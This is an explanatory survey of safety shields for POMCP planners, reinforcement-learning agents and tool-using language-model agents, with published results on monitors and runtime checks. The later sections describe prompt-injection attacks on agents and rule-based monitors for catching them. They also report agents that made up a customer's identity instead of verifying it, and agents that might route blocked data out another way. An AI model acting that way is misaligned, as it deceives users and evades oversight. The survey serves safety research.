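A *centralised* shield calculates the region for the whole problem. A *factored* shield divides the problem into parts, such as the rooms of a building, and works backwards from the room that contains the goal. The places where the robot can safely enter that room become the goals for the neighbouring rooms. This is much faster, but it can miss safe routes that leave a room and come back.

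Like XPOMCP, *prior pruning* removes unsafe actions before the search and does not restrict the later steps of each simulation. *On-the-fly backtracking* checks every step of every simulation. If a simulated action could lead outside the winning region, the algorithm removes it from that point in the search tree.

Sheng and colleagues used 40,000 simulations per decision and ran each method ten times. All four shields avoided unsafe states in every run that they could complete. The table gives the returns for the factored shields, which worked on all nine problems.

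| Problem | Unsafe states per run, no shield | Return, no shield | Return, prior pruning | Return, on-the-fly backtracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles, 6 × 6 grid | 1.0 | 978.9 | 921.7 | 968.7 |
| Obstacles, 8 × 8 | 2.0 | 972.0 | 962.9 | 979.8 |
| Obstacles, 9 × 9 | 1.9 | 974.0 | 939.3 | 964.0 |
| Refuelling, 6 × 6 | 20.4 | 861.4 | 912.8 | 917.8 |
| Refuelling, 9 × 9 | 40.0 | 741.9 | −259.6 | 760.8 |
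| Refuelling, 12 × 12 | 192.1 | −199.0 | −248.4 | 933.6 |
| Rocks, 6 × 6 | 0.7 | 1,001.1 | 840.6 | 1,062.3 |
| Rocks, 8 × 8 | 0.5 | 1,013.3 | 406.6 | 1,091.5 |
| Rocks, 9 × 9 | 1.9 | 1,008.0 | −119.0 | 540.4 |

Prior pruning reduced the return in eight of the nine problems, sometimes severely. Reaching the target earns 1,000 points, so an average return below −100 means that the robot rarely got there, though it did stay safe.

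This happens because restricting only the first action lets the search plan routes that the shield will later block. The robot can repeat this mistake indefinitely. On-the-fly backtracking excludes such routes from the search, and it achieved a higher return than prior pruning in all nine problems.

On-the-fly backtracking also beat the unshielded planner in six of them, most strikingly in the largest refuelling problem. Without a shield, the robot averaged 192 unsafe states and a return of −199, as expected if it soon ran out of fuel and then sat still with a penalty of 1 per step. The shield kept it where it could still reach the goal, and the return rose to 933.6. Like the battery rule, the shield supplied knowledge about the distant future that the search didn't look far enough ahead to find.

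On the largest rock problem, however, the shield reduced the return from 1,008 to 540 while avoiding about two unsafe states per run. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad it is to sample a dangerous rock. The reward function sets the penalty at 20, and by that standard the lost return outweighed the benefit of the shield.

Search times stayed below 1.5 seconds per step with every shield. On-the-fly backtracking made the search about twice as slow in some obstacle problems and more than twice as fast in the largest refuelling problem. Calculating the region beforehand took longer, usually a few seconds, and the centralised version failed to finish within an hour on three of the nine problems. The factored version handled a problem with 1.2 million states.

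Ten runs without an unsafe state are weak evidence on their own, since a shield that failed in a quarter of all runs could still produce ten safe ones. The proofs behind the winning regions are stronger evidence, but these shields work from POMCP's particles, which may miss an unlikely state. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and rely on having enough particles.

#### What this means for the XPOMCP shield

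XPOMCP also uses prior pruning, but its returns did not collapse. The choice of problems probably explains much of this. The driving and battery robots follow a fixed path, and the tiger agent doesn't move, so none of them can take a wrong turn towards an action that the shield will later block. The rocksample robot chooses its route, but if the shield doesn't yet allow it to sample a rock, it can check the rock again from where it stands.

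On-the-fly backtracking would be hard to add to XPOMCP. Particles collect at each point in the tree as the search runs, and Sheng and colleagues' method only requires knowing which states those particles represent. An XPOMCP rule such as "drive fast if the path is at least 91% likely to be clear" requires accurate probabilities, and deep in the tree there may be only a few particles to estimate them from.

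### Steering the search without forbidding anything

A rule can also influence a planner without blocking any action. For example, *Learning logic specifications for soft policy guidance in POMCP* (Mazzi, Meli and colleagues, 2023) uses rules to make the search favour promising actions.

POMCP's usual heuristics for rocksample illustrate this kind of preference. They give promising actions a higher starting value in the search tree, so the search tries those actions first. Suppose the search starts as if ten simulations of a favoured action had already earned an average of 10 points. If the next 990 simulations average only 2 points, the estimate falls to 2.08, and the initial preference has little effect. If a shield wrongly blocked the right action, the search could not correct the mistake.

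The rules for soft guidance are learned from traces by inductive logic programming, as in the work of Veronese and colleagues. *Learning Symbolic Persistent Macro-Actions for POMDP Solving Over Time* (2025) explains that, when ILASP learns from a POMDP planner, each example includes a context that records the circumstances of that step.

On rocksample and the battery problem, rules learned from small versions improved the planner's performance when it had fewer simulations or faced a larger version. *Learning Logic Specifications for Policy Guidance in POMDPs* (Meli, Castellini and Farinelli, 2024) extended the approach to other planners and to pocman, the partially observable version of Pac-Man. Meli and colleagues report that the learned rules outperformed neural networks and matched the best handwritten heuristics while taking less time to compute. The rules also worked in harder conditions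 than those in the training traces, such as bigger grids, more rocks and more aggressive ghosts.

Soft guidance can work with much weaker rules than a shield can. The rules that Veronese and colleagues learned for the warehouse robots predicted only 30% of a robot's actions. Such rules would work very badly as a shield but might still be useful as hints. However, soft guidance does not limit risk. If the search overestimates the value of a dangerous action by enough, the planner will take that action even if the rules favor a different one.

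### Certifying a policy first and shielding the rest

XPOMCP audits and shields the same planner in separate experiments. In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) combine auditing and shielding. They first examine a robot's policy offline to find the situations in which it is certain, or nearly certain, to act safely. A shield then checks the robot's actions only in the remaining situations.

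Large neural networks are too complicated for this kind of analysis, so Corsi and colleagues split the robot's policy in two. A large network condenses camera images and instructions into a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. A second network, with only two layers of 32 units, combines this list with readings from simple sensors, such as distances to nearby obstacles, and chooses the action.

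Only the small network needs checking. A verification program divides the small network's possible inputs into regions and certifies a region if it finds the network's actions there safe for any list of numbers the large network could send. So even if the large network completely misreads an image, the small one should not drive into a wall. The certificate is statistical, with settings meant to give 99.99% confidence that at most 0.5% of the certified volume is unsafe.

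The tests used a simple two-dimensional game, a wheeled robot indoors and a four-legged robot outdoors, all in simulation. For the indoor robot, Corsi and colleagues also tried a version built on SmolVLA, an existing *vision-language-action model*, which turns images and instructions into robot actions.

| Task | Inputs certified | Success without shield | Success with shield | Violations without shield | Actions overridden |
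|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional game | 99.4% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0.09% |
| Indoor robot | 78.9% | 73.1% | 71.3% | 1.3% | 0.12% |
| Indoor robot with SmolVLA | 91.2% | 80.1% | 68.2% | 2.7% | 1.13% |
| Outdoor robot | 82.7% | 89.6% | 87.2% | 1.6% | 0.74% |

With the shield, no task had any violations. The override rates are in the same range as those of the driving shield, which intervened in 12 of 3,500 decisions (0.34%) at c = 90. Certification took between 23 seconds and 55 minutes, but it is done before the robot is in use.

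Corsi and colleagues describe the disruption as small, which is fair for three of the four rows. With SmolVLA, though, the shield prevented violations in 2.7% of episodes but lowered the success rate by 11.9 percentage points. The robot seems to have lost about four successes for every violation prevented. The paper doesn't explain the drop. Possibly the robot kept trying to move forward and the shield kept making it turn until time ran out.

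The SmolVLA version also had the second-largest certified share, so a policy's certified share is a poor guide to how much a shield will disrupt it. As Corsi and colleagues note about the override rate, a robot may spend most of its time in the small uncertified part, for example because its goals are close to walls.

They also prove an upper bound on how much a shield can reduce the return. The bound is the product of the episode's length, the highest density with which the robot visits any situation, the uncertified share of inputs, and the maximum return. The highest density can't be less than 1, so for the SmolVLA robot the bound is at least 500 × 1 × 0.088 × 1, or 44 points. A whole episode can earn at most 1 point and can't lose much more than 5, so the bound doesn't exclude any possible reduction.

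Corsi and colleagues then tried a variant of the indoor policy on a real robot, without further training. The robot had no collisions in 18 episodes with the shield, but collided in five of 18 (27.8%) without it. This is encouraging, but zero collisions in 18 episodes is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 15%.

The robot reached its goal in 61.1% of episodes both with and without the shield, so preventing the collisions did not lead to more successes. The shield can stop a robot from hitting a chair, but the policy still has to find a way around the chair.

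## What happens when a policy learns with a shield and then loses it

In reinforcement learning, an agent starts with a poor policy and acts, usually in a simulator, receiving a reward after each action. A training algorithm then adjusts the policy so the agent more often chooses the actions that led to high rewards.

A policy that learns behind a shield may turn out differently from one that learns without it, because its training includes none of the crashes that the shield prevents. Evaluators may also miss the policy's faults if they only test it with the shield on. POMCP does not learn in this way, so running it behind a shield doesn't change how well it would plan without one.

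Suppose a robot at the top of a staircase tries to drive forward, and the shield makes it stop. The training algorithm must attribute the reward to one of these two actions. If it records "stop", the policy learns nothing about driving forward, but if it records "drive forward", the policy learns that driving forward there is harmless. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends recording the action the robot carried out, because otherwise the algorithm credits actions with results they never had. The book also warns that a policy trained behind a shield may come to rely on it, and describes one remedy, which is to train with an extra penalty so that the policy learns to propose safe actions.

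### Snake with and without a shield

In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer and colleagues tested such a penalty on a two-player version of the computer game Snake. Each player steers a snake through a maze and wins by eating all the apples of its colour first or by making the other snake crash. At each crossing, the shield calculates the chance that each corridor will soon lead to a collision, and blocks any corridor where that chance exceeds a limit.

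An ordinary shield only blocks actions, while an *informed* shield also gives the agent a reward of −100 for each blocked action, as if it had lost the game. Könighofer and colleagues trained a neural network for 270,000 steps under each of four conditions. They then tested each finished policy in 1,000 games without a shield and another 1,000 behind a shield with a 1% limit. The rewards for the agent in the table encouraged it to cut off the other snake, a risky way to win.

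| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 | 43 |
| Ordinary shield, 1% limit | 698 | 906 | 208 |
| Informed shield, 1% limit | 776 | 919 | 143 |
| Informed shield, 50% limit | 741 | 925 | 184 |

With the shield on, the four policies performed so similarly that chance could explain the differences. Without it, the policy trained with no shield was clearly the best. Someone who tested only with the shield on might have picked the policy in the last row, which won 129 fewer games than the best one when both played without the shield. Training rewards were just as misleading, since every shielded agent earned more than the unshielded one.

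The penalty from the stricter informed shield closed a little under half of the gap between ordinary shielded training and unshielded training. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that it didn't close more of the gap because it applies to moves that could lead to a collision later, which makes it harder to learn what causes the collision itself. The size of the penalty may also be a problem, because a move with a 2% chance of a collision gets the same 100-point penalty as a move that is certain to end in one, so the agent can't learn from the penalty which is worse.

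The table covers only one policy for each kind of training, and training again might give somewhat different numbers. But the same pattern appeared with a more cautious agent, which had no incentive to cut off the other snake. Its policies trained without a shield had fewer collisions than the others when all of them played without one.

These results seem to conflict with Scarbro and colleagues' remark that the shield "may be discarded" once the agent has learned an optimal policy. The remark holds for a policy that lists one permitted action for each state. The Snake policy is a neural network that gives every action a value, including actions the shield never let it try. Without the shield, one of those untried actions may have the highest value.

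### Adding the shield only after training

In the Snake experiment, it made little difference how a policy had trained as long as the shield was on during the test. Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, found a much larger difference. They compared agents that trained behind a shield with agents that received one only afterwards, and tested both with the shield on. (They call these pre-shielding and post-shielding, but other papers use the same terms for shields that act before or after the agent chooses.)

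Brorholt and colleagues used five test problems, including a bouncing ball, an oil pump and a car that has to follow another car as closely as possible without hitting it. Overall, the agents trained with the shield did better. The table gives the results for the car, where a lower cost is better. For the agent trained without a shield, they tried four ways of choosing a replacement action when more than one was safe.

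| Training | Replacement for a blocked action | Average cost | Average interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the shield | random safe action | 11,371 | 13.50 |
| Without the shield | the one that leads to fewest interventions | 11,791 | 11.43 |
| Without the shield | the one that leads to the lowest cost | 10,768 | 17.43 |
| Without the shield | the agent's own preference | 11,493 | 14.55 |
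| With the shield | not applicable | 6,912 | not applicable |

Training behind the shield reduced the cost by 39% compared with random replacement. Choosing replacements more cleverly achieved only about a seventh of that reduction at best. Following the agent's own preference was slightly worse than choosing at random. (The paper prints this change as −1.1%, but its figures show an increase.)

Brorholt and colleagues explain that an agent trained without the shield may have learned an unsafe strategy that conflicts with the shield. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that most shields added to a finished policy step in only when the agent is about to do something unsafe. By then, a car may have to brake hard and lose ground. The policy then returns to the same strategy, and the shield may have to step in again. An agent that trains with the shield experiences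 the effects of these interruptions and can learn to drive in a way that avoids them. POMCP had a similar problem when its search planned routes that the shield later blocked.

The number of interventions is a poor guide to the cost. The method of choosing replacements that led to the most interventions had the lowest cost, and the method that led to the fewest had the highest.

The 39% figure may overstate the usual benefit. During training, the agent without a shield received a penalty of only 10 for a crash, compared with a total cost of more than 10,000, so it had little incentive to learn to drive safely. In Snake, the unshielded agent lost 100 points for a collision, as much as it could gain by winning, which may be why adding a shield afterwards disrupted its play so little.

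### Removing the shield suddenly or gradually

Könighofer and colleagues removed the shield after training ended, whereas Carr and colleagues removed it partway through and let the agent keep learning. Carr's team used six problems in which the agent can't fully observe the state, such as crossing a grid with hidden traps, and trained for 5,000 episodes. After 1,000 episodes, they either switched the shield off or faded it out by applying it with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0. During the fade, some unsafe actions went through and the agent received the penalty for them.

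| Shield | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| On throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Sudden removal | 1,867 | 502 |
| Gradual removal | 27 | 5 |

The figures are averages over the six problems, counting at most one violation per episode. After sudden removal, the agent broke the safety rule in 47% of its remaining training episodes, so it had learned rather little about safety while shielded. Gradual removal worked far better, with 27 violations during training and only 5 afterwards, compared with 502 afterwards for sudden removal. The count of 27 slightly understates the agent's mistakes, since the shield was still preventing some of them while it was being phased out.

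Even the agent that suddenly lost its shield ended up with half as many violations as the one that never had a shield, which seems to contradict the Snake results. One reason is that it had 4,000 more episodes to learn from its mistakes. Another is that success was rare in several of these problems. In the grid with traps, an agent that moved at random crashed after about 12 steps without a shield, but reached the goal after about 47 steps with one. The shield kept the agent from experiencing failure but let it succeed much more often. In Snake, the unshielded agent probably experienced plenty of both success and failure.

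Gradually removing the shield requires some real violations, so it suits a simulator better than a hospital. Carr and colleagues recommend it when the shield is too cautious and entering a forbidden state is unfortunate but not dangerous. They also note that a policy without a shield is easier to verify.

*Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (He, León and Belardinelli, 2021) describes a shield that relies on a world model the agent learns during training. Early on, that model may label safe states as unsafe, and the shield could then prevent the exploration needed to correct it. The agent therefore trains without the shield until the model's predictions of violations stop improving much. It also receives a penalty whenever the shield detects a violation, which should reduce how often the shield has to intervene over time.

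### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Training without a shield does not reliably produce a safe policy either. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025), agents trained without a shield still reached unsafe states in all but one environment after training, while the shielded agents never did. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that an unshielded agent in a grid with lava learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training. The Snake results therefore do not show that engineers should train a policy without a shield and then run it without one.

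*CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) challenges those results more directly. Its method uses a control barrier function, a formula that limits how fast a robot may approach the edge of a safe region. During training, the method corrects the robot's actions and adjusts the rewards to favour safer behaviour. The paper reports that a humanoid robot trained this way avoided obstacles and climbed stairs in the real world with no shield at run time. This suggests that a policy can learn a shield's constraints if the training rewards reflect them well, which limits the Snake finding. However, the demonstration covers particular tasks and does not guarantee that the robot will respect the constraints everywhere.

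*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found a similar gap between protected training and unprotected tests in language models. The models trained with a safety guardrail in their context, rather than a shield that blocks actions, and were tested without it. GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, achieved the highest average reward in training (0.855, compared with 0.793 and 0.784 for two alternatives), but its model was no safer than before once the guardrail was removed. The alternatives improved more on the test, but they trained on 30 prompts instead of 1,000, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. It still supports the narrower point that results under protection can be a bad guide to results without it.

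### If the shield always stays on

If nobody ever removes the shield, the policy's dependence on it may not matter. The best argument for this view is a theorem in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025). ("Safety filter" is the usual term in robotics for a shield on continuous movements.) The theorem assumes a perfect shield, which blocks exactly those actions that could take the agent out of its winning region. It also assumes that the agent starts in that region and that the environment doesn't change.

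When an agent learns with a shield, the shield becomes part of its environment. The shield leaves every safe policy unchanged and lets through only safe behavior, so the best return with the shield is the same as the best return of any safe policy. A training algorithm that would find the best policy in an ordinary environment will also find the best policy in the shielded one.

Oh and colleagues tested this on two driving tasks, with five training runs for each method. One version of their shield allows an action only if a simulation shows that the car could still stop safely afterwards. It had no violations, and its returns matched or exceeded those of two standard methods that train without a shield.

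The theorem applies to the policy and the shield as a pair. If stopping is the best action at the top of the staircase, and the shield turns "drive forward" into "stop", then proposing either action earns the same return. A policy that always proposes driving forward there is still optimal by this measure, and training does not discourage that proposal. Training does discourage unsafe proposals if the shield's replacement lowers the return. This may be why the robot policies in *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), which keep the same shield in training and in use, learn to avoid needless interventions.

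So dependence on a shield need not reduce the return while the shield works properly, but real shields may fail. Oh and colleagues tested a second shield that relied on a neural network's estimate of safety. It let some violations through, though fewer than occurred in training without a shield. *FAITH* (2026) also trains a policy through a learned shield, and acknowledges that its safety result does not guarantee that the deployed system is safe, because the shield is only an approximation.

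A shield can also become outdated. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) changed a system's mass and braking force without updating its shield. Collisions followed, mainly when the brakes were weak or the mass was high, even though the shield remained active. Updating the shield eliminated the collisions, but it then had to intervene more often when the brakes were weak.

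The shield may be too slow. Könighofer and colleagues give no upper limit on how long their calculation can take, and they recommend it only where the agent has an alternative, such as waiting. Looking 20 steps ahead in Snake took less than a second on average but about three seconds in the worst case.

When a shield fails, the outcome depends on the policy behind it. Removing the shield reduced wins by 208 in 1,000 games for the Snake policy trained with an ordinary shield, almost five times the reduction for the policy trained without one. Engineers therefore may not be able to rely on the policy to avoid risky actions if the shield fails.

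### What an auditor needs to record

The actions an agent carries out behind a shield, and its test scores there, reflect both the policy and the shield. In *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022) evaluated their agents in grids with pits, with the shields on. This is a sensible way to measure the whole system's performance, but we can't tell from the scores whether the policies themselves had learned to avoid the pits.

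To judge the policy, an auditor also needs the actions that it proposed and the shield blocked. A useful log would contain, for each decision:

- the state or belief
- the action that the policy proposed, with its estimated risk
- the action that the agent carried out
- the shield's limit at the time.

Blocked proposals are easy to record with a post-posed shield, but a pre-emptive shield leaves none to record. If the policy is a neural network that gives every action a value, the log can include the values of the blocked actions. For POMCP, an auditor could rerun the search offline from the recorded belief with every action allowed. That would uncover the bad decisions that the shield hid in the tiger problem.

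Counting blocked proposals does not measure exactly how often the policy would fail without the shield. Many blocked actions would have turned out fine, especially under a 1% limit. The shield also keeps the agent away from dangerous situations, so the log contains little about how the policy would act in them. The simplest solution, where a good simulator exists, is to test the policy in it with the shield off. Könighofer and colleagues did this every 10,000 training steps, which is how they noticed that the shielded agents were falling behind even though their training rewards looked better.

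The shield needs a separate test, because a well-trained policy may rarely attempt an action that the shield has to block. Brorholt and colleagues tested their shield for the bouncing ball with an agent that chose its actions at random, and ran it a million times. They found no violations except at the coarsest settings.

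## Replayed logs and live checks for language-model agents

A language-model agent plans in text and acts through *tools*, which are programs it can call to search a mailbox, send money or change a flight booking. Its trace lists these calls with their arguments and results, and the messages between the agent and the user. The trace usually contains no explicit belief from which to calculate a risk, so the rules tend to concern the order of events. A typical rule is that the agent must not delete anything until someone has approved the deletion.

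An engineer can run such a rule over stored logs, place it in front of the tools to check each call before it takes effect, or check the agent's plan before it starts. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies and compares these three options. One system in the review, AgentProof, checks the diagram of an agent's workflow in under a second, even for diagrams with 5,000 nodes, and its result covers every run that follows the diagram. But this works only if someone has fixed the workflow in advance, and most agents decide what to do as they go along. A run-time check can handle those agents, but it can't judge actions they haven't yet proposed. An audit after the run can examine the complete sequence of actions, but it comes too late to prevent any of them. Dantas and colleagues found no method that both covers whole runs and works for agents that improvise.

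### Five rules for recorded attacks

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested how well rules about the order of events can detect attacks in stored logs. Without running any agents, they fed recorded runs from published security benchmarks to MonPoly, a program that checks a sequence of events against a logical formula.

Their main source was AgentDojo, a benchmark for *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email. They focused on its runs of GPT-4o, a 2024 model. They also used STAC, a set of 483 attacks in which harmless-looking tool calls lead up to a harmful one.

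The five rules all have the same form: a risky action requires an earlier approval. They apply to destroying data, switching off a protection, committing money, sending information out, and operating a device or changing its settings. The first rule says that, at every point in the trace and for every object a,

destructive(a) → approved(a) at some earlier time.

Rules written in this logic can also set time limits, such as "approved within the last 24 hours". Kekatos and colleagues could test these only on logs they wrote themselves, because none of the benchmarks records the time of a call.

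Before MonPoly applies a rule, another program sorts the calls into types by looking for certain words in the tools' names. In one STAC chain, the agent searched a database, read a record, called a tool for confirming deletions and then called one for deleting. The program labelled the third call an approval and the fourth destructive, so the rule was satisfied. Every chain in STAC is an attack, so this counts as a miss. In another chain, the agent sent data out with no approval anywhere in the log, and MonPoly flagged it under the rule for sending information.

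| Recorded runs | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| STAC, attacks | 483 | 71.8% |
| AgentDojo, successful attacks | 1,931 | 70.1% |
| AgentDojo, ordinary runs without an attack | 123 | 29.3% |

The rules did much worse on R-Judge, a third benchmark, where they flagged 23.6% of unsafe records and 16.3% of safe ones. Most of the unsafe records there involve problems such as bad advice or privacy breaches, which rules about types of action can't detect.

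#### Rules about approval without any approvals

The AgentDojo logs contain no approvals, because in each run the user sends a single message to set the task and cannot approve anything afterwards. Every risky action therefore breaks a rule, and Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a list of keywords would have produced the same verdicts.

The results therefore depend heavily on the kind of work. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of ordinary runs, because a banking agent routinely makes payments. In the travel tasks, where the agent seldom moves money or sends anything out, they flagged 16.5% of successful attacks and 11.1% of ordinary runs.

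Approvals are missing from these benchmarks, but not from agents' logs in general. Kekatos and colleagues also looked at 1,980 recorded conversations from τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents whose policy requires them to ask before changing a customer's records. In 52.5% of the conversations, the customer explicitly gave permission before the agent made a change. The rules could separate approved actions from unapproved ones in logs like these, but τ-bench contains no labelled attacks to test them on.

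### Why the rules suit human review and not blocking

Suppose a company's agent carries out 1,000 tasks, and attackers succeed in 10 of them. At AgentDojo's overall rates, the five rules would flag 7 of those 10 runs and about 290 of the other 990.

The rules are useful for an audit because a reviewer could read about 300 logs instead of 1,000 and find most of the attacks, if they stay attentive through 290 false alarms. A shield with the same rules would interrupt 290 legitimate tasks to stop at most 7 attacks. Kekatos and colleagues therefore recommend the rules for *triage* (choosing logs for people to read), but not for automatic blocking.

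The rules flagged 36 runs (29.3%) in a sample of only 123, so the true rate could be anywhere from 22% to 38%. But they flagged at least 16.7% of ordinary runs for each of the 22 models in AgentDojo's records, and even that would be far too many for a shield.

The timing of a warning also matters much more to a shield than to an audit. In AgentDojo's successful attacks, the first warning came:

- before the final harmful call in 52.4% of cases
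- at that call in 17.7%
- never in 29.9%.

A shield checks a call before the tool runs, so a warning at the harmful call would still come in time to block it. But the early warnings are weaker evidence than they seem, because half of them came no more than one call ahead and some may have had nothing to do with the attack. If an agent sends an email the user asked for and an attacker's instructions then lead it to send another, the rule flags the first email. Blocking that email would annoy the user and might not stop the attack. In STAC, where the harm comes in the last call, only 11.8% of attacks triggered a warning before that call.

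#### A more specific rule for payments

A rule can do better if it uses more of the log. Kekatos and colleagues describe two banking runs in which the agent makes the same three calls to read the inbox, look up past transactions and send money. In the ordinary run, it pays a supplier that appears in the past transactions, but in the attacked run, it pays an account that appears only in the text of an email.

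Checking the payment call alone cannot distinguish these runs, so they wrote a more specific rule that flags a payment only if the payee has not already appeared in the account's records. The original rule about money, used without the other four, flagged 79.2% of successful banking attacks and 44.0% of ordinary banking runs. (The false-alarm rate for all five rules is also 79.2%, by coincidence.) The more specific rule flagged 70.0% of the attacks and 24.0% of the ordinary runs. Rules of this kind are only as trustworthy as the earlier log entries they rely on.

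The false-alarm rate nearly halved, and the rule still caught most attacks. But a shield with this rule would interrupt about a quarter of ordinary banking tasks, because people sometimes pay someone new.

### Identical verdicts from an audit and a live check

Some violations are impossible to detect from the conversation alone. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to share everything in an onboarding folder with a new engineer. One of the files has an innocent name but is restricted to managers and human resources. The agent cannot know this, so it shares the file. In 60 cases of this general kind, each of the five models tested broke the company's policy at least 90% of the time.

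The checker, Sentinel, has access to a model of the company that records who belongs to which group and who may receive which document. For each call that would send, share or delete something, Sentinel works out what the company's records would look like afterwards and tests the result against seven rules. It classified 93.0% of the runs correctly, compared with 68.8% for a filter that could inspect only the visible text. It wrongly flagged 5 of 295 safe runs.

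This false-alarm rate is far lower than in the replay study, which suggests that a checker with the right information can be precise enough to block actions. But the conditions were favourable, because the model of the company was complete and Wu and Gong wrote it as part of the same benchmark as the test cases.

Sentinel's verdicts on all 2,975 calls in 1,134 traces were the same whether it examined each completed trace or went through the trace as if each call were about to happen.

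This result had to come out as it did. Sentinel is a fixed function of the call, its arguments and the session so far, so the same inputs must produce the same verdict whenever it runs. The test confirms that the software works as designed. An engineer can take some practical reassurance from it, since a rule that has performed well on stored logs won't judge the same calls differently when it goes live. (An auditor would need the company's records as they were at the time, because the verdict on an email could change if its recipient has since left.)

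### Why equal verdicts don't mean equal outcomes

In their comparison, Wu and Gong simulated even the "online" check on finished traces. Sentinel never stopped a running agent, so the experiment can't show what an agent would have done if stopped.

In one of their test cases, a user asks an agent to read an overview written for a partner company, then a confidential financial report, and then to email a combined summary to someone outside the company. Sentinel allows the agent to read both documents but rejects the email, whether it runs live or afterwards. An audit rejects the email after the summary has left the company, while a live check blocks it beforehand and leaves the agent to respond to the refusal. The agent might leave out the confidential figures, ask the user what to do, try to send the figures in some other way, or give up. The log doesn't show which it would do, because the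 email went through in the recorded run.

A check has no effect on the agent until it blocks something, so live runs should resemble recorded ones up to that point. A replay can therefore predict the first block in a run, but not what follows. The figure of 29.3% is a reasonable estimate of how many ordinary tasks a shield would interrupt at least once. It doesn't measure how many of those tasks would fail, because a user might approve the blocked action in a few seconds, or the agent might abandon the task.

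The events in a log after the first call that a live shield would have blocked might never have happened with the shield running. If a log contains five flagged calls, a live shield might have blocked only the first, because the agent then changed course, or twenty, because the agent kept trying. Kekatos and colleagues measured whether a rule would flag a recorded run, and they leave how agents adapt to a shield for future work.

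The POMCP experiments didn't have this problem, because Mazzi and colleagues reran the planner with the shield active. POMCP also chooses only among the actions the shield allows. A language-model agent, however, receives a refusal as text, and its next action depends on how the model responds to that text.

### Live results: agents often fail to recover

*The Verifier Tax* (2026) measured what happens after a block. It tested two fairly small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on τ-bench's airline and retail tasks. The live check intercepted up to 94% of the actions that broke the policy, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both successfully and safely. GPT-OSS-20B recovered after a block 21% of the time in simpler tasks, and recovery in complex retail tasks was close to zero. In many of the tasks completed unsafely, the agent made up a customer's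 identity instead of verifying it.

A replay would have shown the 94% but not the 5%. Blocking may not be the cause of the low rate of safe success, though, since a weak agent may do badly with or without a shield. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of this finding as "very low", their lowest grade, because it rests on one study of one benchmark, reported without margins of error.

Agents may recover so badly from being blocked because their training data contains few examples of what to do after a refusal, though nobody has tested this. Each block would then put the agent in an unfamiliar situation where it is more likely to make a mistake, and that mistake may lead to another unfamiliar situation. In the worst case, the expected number of mistakes grows with the square of the number of steps instead of in proportion to it.

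### Telling the agent what to do next

If agents fail because they don't know what to do after a refusal, a shield could give them instructions. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) describes a system that does this. Before the agent goes into use, a language model turns the company's written policy into a graph of the steps each kind of request requires. For example, an agent may have to identify the customer, check that they are eligible for a change, describe the change and get a clear "yes".

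During a conversation, a second language model acts as a verifier. After each user message, the verifier works out how far the agent has progressed through the graph and tells the agent the next required step. If the agent tries to change a record too early, PolicyGuide removes the call and returns the missing step. It blocks only the first such call after each user message, so Kang and colleagues describe it as advisory and don't claim that it guarantees compliance.

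The table compares PolicyGuide with an unguarded agent and two systems that check only the calls that would change a record. ToolGuard checks these calls with ordinary code. PolicyGuard uses a language model, which also explains how to correct a call that it blocks. The results are for 50 airline tasks from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, with GPT-5.4 as the agent. In 24 of the tasks the agent should refuse a forbidden change, and in the other 26 it should make a permitted one. The agent attempted each task four times.

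| System | Forbidden changes: success rate | Permitted changes: success rate | All tasks: success rate | Tasks with four successes out of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 86.5% | 43.3% | 64.0% | 46% |
| ToolGuard | 96.9% | 21.2% | 57.5% | 52% |
| PolicyGuard | 100% | 44.2% | 71.0% | 58% |
| PolicyGuide | 97.9% | 58.7% | 77.5% | 62% |

ToolGuard prevented most of the forbidden changes but halved the success rate on permitted ones, so the agent completed fewer tasks overall than it did with no guard. PolicyGuard prevented every forbidden change and left the success rate on permitted ones about the same. Only PolicyGuide clearly improved both the prevention of forbidden changes and the success rate on permitted ones. These results are much better than those in *The Verifier Tax*, perhaps because GPT-5.4 is a far stronger model, but blocking alone can still prevent a lot of legitimate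 work.

With only 50 tasks, the difference between PolicyGuide and PolicyGuard could be due to chance. The same is true in retail, where the two systems and the unguarded agent succeeded four times out of four on 60% to 61% of tasks. The strongest evidence comes from 114 telecom tasks:

| System | Success rate | Tasks with four successes out of four |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 38.4% | 19.3% |
| PolicyGuard | 40.6% | 20.2% |
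| PolicyGuide | 86.6% | 61.4% |

#### When there is no call to block

Kang and colleagues attribute the difference between the domains to how much of each policy concerns the order of steps. In the telecom policy, 54% of the requirements specify that one step must follow the outcome of another, compared with less than 5% in the airline and retail policies. To fix a customer's phone, the agent has to diagnose the fault, tell the customer which setting to change, and then check that the change worked. Because the customer makes the change, the agent can get all of these steps wrong without making a call that a shield could block.

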